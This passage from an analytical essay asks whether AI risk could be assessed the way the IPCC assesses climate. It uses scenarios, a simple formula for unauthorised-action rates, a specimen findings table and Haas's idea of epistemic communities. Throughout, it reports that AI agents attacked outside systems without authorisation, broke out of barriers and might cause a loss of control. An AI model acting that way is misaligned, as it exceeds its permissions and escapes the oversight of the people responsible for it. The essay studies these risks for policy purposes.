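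Those researchers also have more at stake than climate scientists do. Raising an estimate of climate sensitivity does not usually change the value of a climate scientist's employer's shares. United Nations University notes that most AI innovation happens in private companies, and that earlier scientific panels, which dealt mainly with academic or public research, never fully confronted the resulting conflicts of interest. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, but thinks it could manage the problem as it does when choosing reviewers for papers. That seems optimistic, because if most of the people who understand a subject have ties to the same few companies, a replacement reviewer may have the same conflict as the first.

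The bias is also hard to correct for because it could go either way. A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to advertise how powerful its products are. Independent academics have interests too, since someone known for warnings or for scepticism may find it embarrassing to change sides. An assessment could let company staff supply data and answer questions but not vote on findings, or it could publish their votes separately. If staff and outsiders then agreed, readers would have more reason to believe the findings.

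The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, offers a partial precedent. Governments nominate its experts, and some of those governments had an interest in defending their nuclear weapons. The committee assesses the effects of radiation but leaves safety standards to other bodies. United Nations University credits this separation with preserving trust during international tension. A similar separation for AI would stop the experts who assess the evidence from also writing the rules, though it would not remove their commercial interests.

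### An object that keeps changing

Climate sensitivity hardly changes from one decade to the next, so a study from 1979 could still help the IPCC in 2021. AI changes while assessors are writing about it. If the length of software tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 4,000-fold in seven years, a typical interval between IPCC reports. Even the yearly findings of the UN's AI panel may be out of date before governments discuss them.

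Climate scientists separate the climate's changing state from its response to carbon dioxide, which is much more stable. AI researchers could look for similarly stable relationships, such as one between the length of a task and how many unauthorised actions an agent takes. Nobody has shown that any such relationship lasts from one generation of models to the next, and a new training method might change it. Until someone does, each finding should name the systems it covers and expire on a stated date unless assessors renew it.

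Because AI changes quickly, some forecasts about it can be tested sooner than climate forecasts. Climate scientists had to wait decades to compare the Charney group's expectations with measured warming, but a forecast about next year's AI agents can be checked within a year. If researchers published many such forecasts, they could soon find out which forecasting methods work, at least for common events.

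Forecasts about AI can also change the outcomes they predict, whereas clouds respond to warming in the same way whatever the IPCC publishes. A company that reads a warning about AI systems breaking out may strengthen its barriers, which could make the warning turn out wrong. A forecast of rapid progress may attract investment that speeds up progress, which could make the forecast come true.

A useful assessment is still possible, because climate science has the same problem with emissions. The organisers of the 1985 Villach conference said in its closing statement, quoted by Hughes, that government policies could "profoundly" affect the rate and degree of future warming. Climate scientists cannot predict those policies from physics, so they use scenarios.

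### Scenarios for capability and safeguards

An emissions scenario is an assumed path for future emissions. Scientists calculate the warming that would follow, without having to say how probable the path is. When the IPCC gave a likely sea level rise for very high emissions, "likely" described the sea's response to those emissions, not the chance that people would emit so much. Scenarios suit decision-makers who can list the possible outcomes but not "estimate their probabilities", a phrase Haas quotes from the philosopher Jon Elster.

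An AI scenario would need two paths, one for what agents can do and one for how well companies control them. A simple model shows how these might fit together. Suppose a task has n steps, and at each step there is a small chance p that the agent does something unauthorised. The chance that this happens at least once during the task is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The capability scenario sets n, because more capable agents can complete longer tasks, and the safeguards scenario sets p. The table uses invented values to show how many runs in a million would include an unauthorised action.

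| Steps in the task | Weak safeguards (p is 1 in 100,000) | Strong safeguards (p is 1 in 10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 95,000 | 1,000 |

On tasks of the same length, agents misbehave roughly a hundredth as often with strong safeguards as with weak ones. But with strong safeguards, they would misbehave as often on 10,000-step tasks as they did with weak safeguards on 100-step tasks. If the number of steps doubled every seven months, longer tasks would cancel the benefit of the better safeguards in a little under four years, or in just over two if it doubled every four months.

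The model assumes that p stays constant as agents become more capable, but the two main camps disagree about this. *AI 2027* suggests that p would rise, while Kapoor and Narayanan think that companies could keep it low. Both camps could accept the table and still disagree about which values to use. Testers could measure p in each new generation of agents, and a steady rise or fall would be evidence for one side.

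Scientists can convert almost any mixture of gases into radiative forcing, which makes very different emissions scenarios comparable. This model uses the number of steps, which doesn't summarise capability nearly as well. Two agents might handle tasks of the same length, although one is far better at finding security flaws. The table also treats a harmless unauthorised message and an attack on a hospital as the same kind of event, so a real assessment would need separate rates for different degrees of harm.

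Climate scenarios can also depend on assumptions that readers easily miss. Many of the IPCC scenarios that kept warming below the agreed limit relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with technologies that barely existed. Pearce and Mahony explain that this would have meant giving vast areas of land to bioenergy crops, and that the IPCC underplayed how much the scenarios depended on carbon removal. An AI scenario with "strong safeguards" could similarly depend on a monitoring system that nobody has built. Anyone who writes such a scenario should state which safeguards already exist, who has tested them and what they would cost.

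### A specimen assessment

The table below, made for this reference, illustrates how an assessment might use the IPCC's scales. No panel has reviewed the statements, and the grades for agreement are inferred from what experts have published, not from a vote.

| | Statement | Evidence | Agreement | How to express it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Core finding** | In 2026, agents from more than one AI company attacked outside systems without their developers' authorisation | Robust | High | As fact |
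| **Core finding** | The length of software tasks that leading agents can complete has grown rapidly since 2019 | Robust | High | High confidence |
| **Core finding** | No method has been publicly shown to keep unauthorised actions by current agents below one in 10,000 runs in ordinary use | Medium | Medium | Medium confidence |
| **Uncertain quantity** | Doubling time of that task length since 2024: three to seven months | Medium | Medium | Likely, with medium confidence |
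| **Uncertain quantity** | Strength of the feedback when AI speeds up AI research: roughly 0.6 to 1.1 | Limited | Low | Low confidence, with no probability |
| **Uncertain quantity** | Chance of an irreversible loss of control by 2100 | Limited | Low | Rival views side by side |

The finding about attacks can be stated as fact because the companies disclosed them, outside investigators examined the largest, and sceptics accept that they happened. The finding about task length also has broad support, although it covers only software tasks and does not show how useful agents are at work.

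The finding about control gets only medium confidence because a company may have a better method that it has not published, and some security practitioners think existing methods are good enough. The confidence level also depends on the failure rate specified in the finding. If the rate were one in ten runs, the finding would probably be false, since OpenAI's tests suggest that ordinary safeguards make a large difference. If it were one in a billion, hardly anyone would dispute the finding.

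Of the three uncertain quantities, only the doubling time warrants a probability range, because researchers can calculate it from a series of measurements, the kind of basis the IPCC asks for. Confidence is only medium because much of the evidence comes from one organisation's tasks, and the best agents have begun to exceed what those tasks can measure. The range describes recent growth and is not a forecast.

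The figures for feedback come from putting different inputs into one equation, and nobody has shown that the true value has a 66 per cent chance of lying between them. A panel could print both figures with their inputs and a low confidence rating, which would make readers less likely to mistake them for a calculated probability range.

For loss of control, even a low-confidence range would mislead readers. The nearest published figures are for existential catastrophe, where the concerned group's median was 20 per cent and the sceptical group's was 0.12 per cent. The average of the two, about 10 per cent, matches neither group's typical view. A panel should instead set out each view with its assumptions, the number of experts who hold it and the evidence that would change their minds.

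Haas gives another reason to treat this quantity differently. He writes that governments need expert communities to explain how physical or social processes work and what different actions would probably lead to, rather than guess the probability of single events. A panel that followed him would spend more effort explaining how AI agents break out than voting on the chance of catastrophe. A government considering a halt to AI development would still want to know that chance, but it would at least see how little support there is for any particular number.

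### What shared causal beliefs require

Haas's criterion of shared causal beliefs could mean that members of an epistemic community agree on the mechanism, the direction or the size of an effect. They use these beliefs to work out how possible policies would lead to the outcomes they want.

Experts need to agree on the mechanism, at least in outline, and not only on the direction of the effect, before they can recommend the same policy for the same reason. Suppose two experts agree that burning coal warms the planet, but one blames the carbon dioxide and the other blames the heat from the furnaces. The first would support capturing carbon dioxide at the chimney, which the second would think pointless.

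Haas does not require members to agree on the size of an effect. He expects them to have internal and often intense debates, which can refine their ideas and produce a new consensus. But an expert who thinks an effect may be close to zero can hardly believe that it contributes to a problem. The most reasonable reading is that members must agree on the effect's direction and main mechanism, and that it is large enough to matter, but can disagree about how large it is.

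Climate scientists meet this standard. They agree that carbon dioxide traps heat, that more of it causes more warming and that the warming is not negligible. Participants at the 1985 Villach conference, whom some scholars regard as the core of the climate epistemic community, agreed on these points while estimates of sensitivity still ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Three years later, participants at a conference in Toronto called on wealthy countries to cut their emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. They could agree that emissions should fall without knowing the precise sensitivity, although a better estimate would have helped them decide how far.

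Scholars disagree about whether the IPCC itself is an epistemic community. Matthew Paterson, a political scientist whom Hughes quotes, saw the panel as the epistemic community "at its most organised". Haas has been more sceptical and thinks governments set up the IPCC partly to regain control from scientists who had pushed climate change up the political agenda too quickly. Governments elect its chair, for example, so they can keep out someone who might be too effective. He also blamed the slow political response on American resistance and the unequal costs of cutting emissions. None of these objections depends on how wide the sensitivity range is.

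Other critics question how much expert agreement explains. Karen Litfin, who studied negotiations over the ozone layer, and Maarten Hajer, who studied acid rain, focused less on communities of scientists and more on how people compete to define a problem. Steven Bernstein accepts that an epistemic community helped raise the profile of climate change, but argues that environmental ideas must also fit the prevailing economic order to succeed. These arguments suggest that shared causal beliefs may not lead to action, but they do not show that climate scientists lacked such beliefs.

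### Whether AI experts share them

AI experts nearly meet Haas's criterion in the case of today's agents. Most would accept that training can reinforce attempts to get around restrictions, that weak barriers let those attempts succeed, and that stronger barriers would mean fewer break-outs. The argument over whether the model or the test was more to blame for the July attack is mainly about the size of each contribution, and the criterion allows disagreement about that.

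Experts are much further apart on catastrophe, with estimates of 20 and 0.12 per cent, but even the sceptics' figure, taken literally, gives a reason to act. A 0.12 per cent chance of losing all 8 billion people means almost 10 million expected deaths. The experts' disagreement about the mechanism is a larger obstacle to carrying over the climate structure. Some expect advanced systems to pursue goals of their own, while others expect tools and think the danger comes from the people and companies who use them. Like the two experts on coal, they could agree that AI makes disasters more likely and still want different policies. The first group might fund alignment research, while the second might prefer liability laws.

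Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from professions. He writes that economists as a whole are a profession, but a school such as the Keynesians can be an epistemic community because its members share values and policy aims as well as methods. AI researchers as a whole are closer to a profession. The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction shared a priority, but the statement included no account of how extinction would happen. Haas classes groups that share values but not causal beliefs with interest groups and social movements. Some signatories do share a detailed causal account, so there may be a smaller epistemic community among them.

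He also offers a way to tell experts from lobbyists. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In whaling, for example, he distinguishes the scientists who study whales from the industry and the environmental campaigners. AI experts have not yet faced such a severe test. Both of the main camps have revised some of their forecasts, but each has kept its main theory. Experts would be easier to trust if they said in advance which results would make them abandon their theory.

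The choice of participants also affects how much a group can agree on. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticises research on epistemic communities for concentrating on scientists, although Haas's definition covers any profession with recognised expertise. For AI agents, a group without security practitioners would lack many of the people who know how barriers fail. But a wider group may find it harder to agree. *Whose views?*, an article from the Canadian research centre CIPS, argues that if the IPCC admitted more disciplines and kinds of knowledge, its reports would contain more useful ideas but could no longer claim a consensus.

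The IPCC partly avoids this problem by assessing the physical science separately from the effects of warming and the ways to limit it. An AI panel could likewise have engineers and security practitioners write the findings on what agents do and which barriers stop them. Economists, lawyers and people whose work depends on AI would assess the consequences in a separate group, so their disagreements would not have to weaken the sentence about break-outs.
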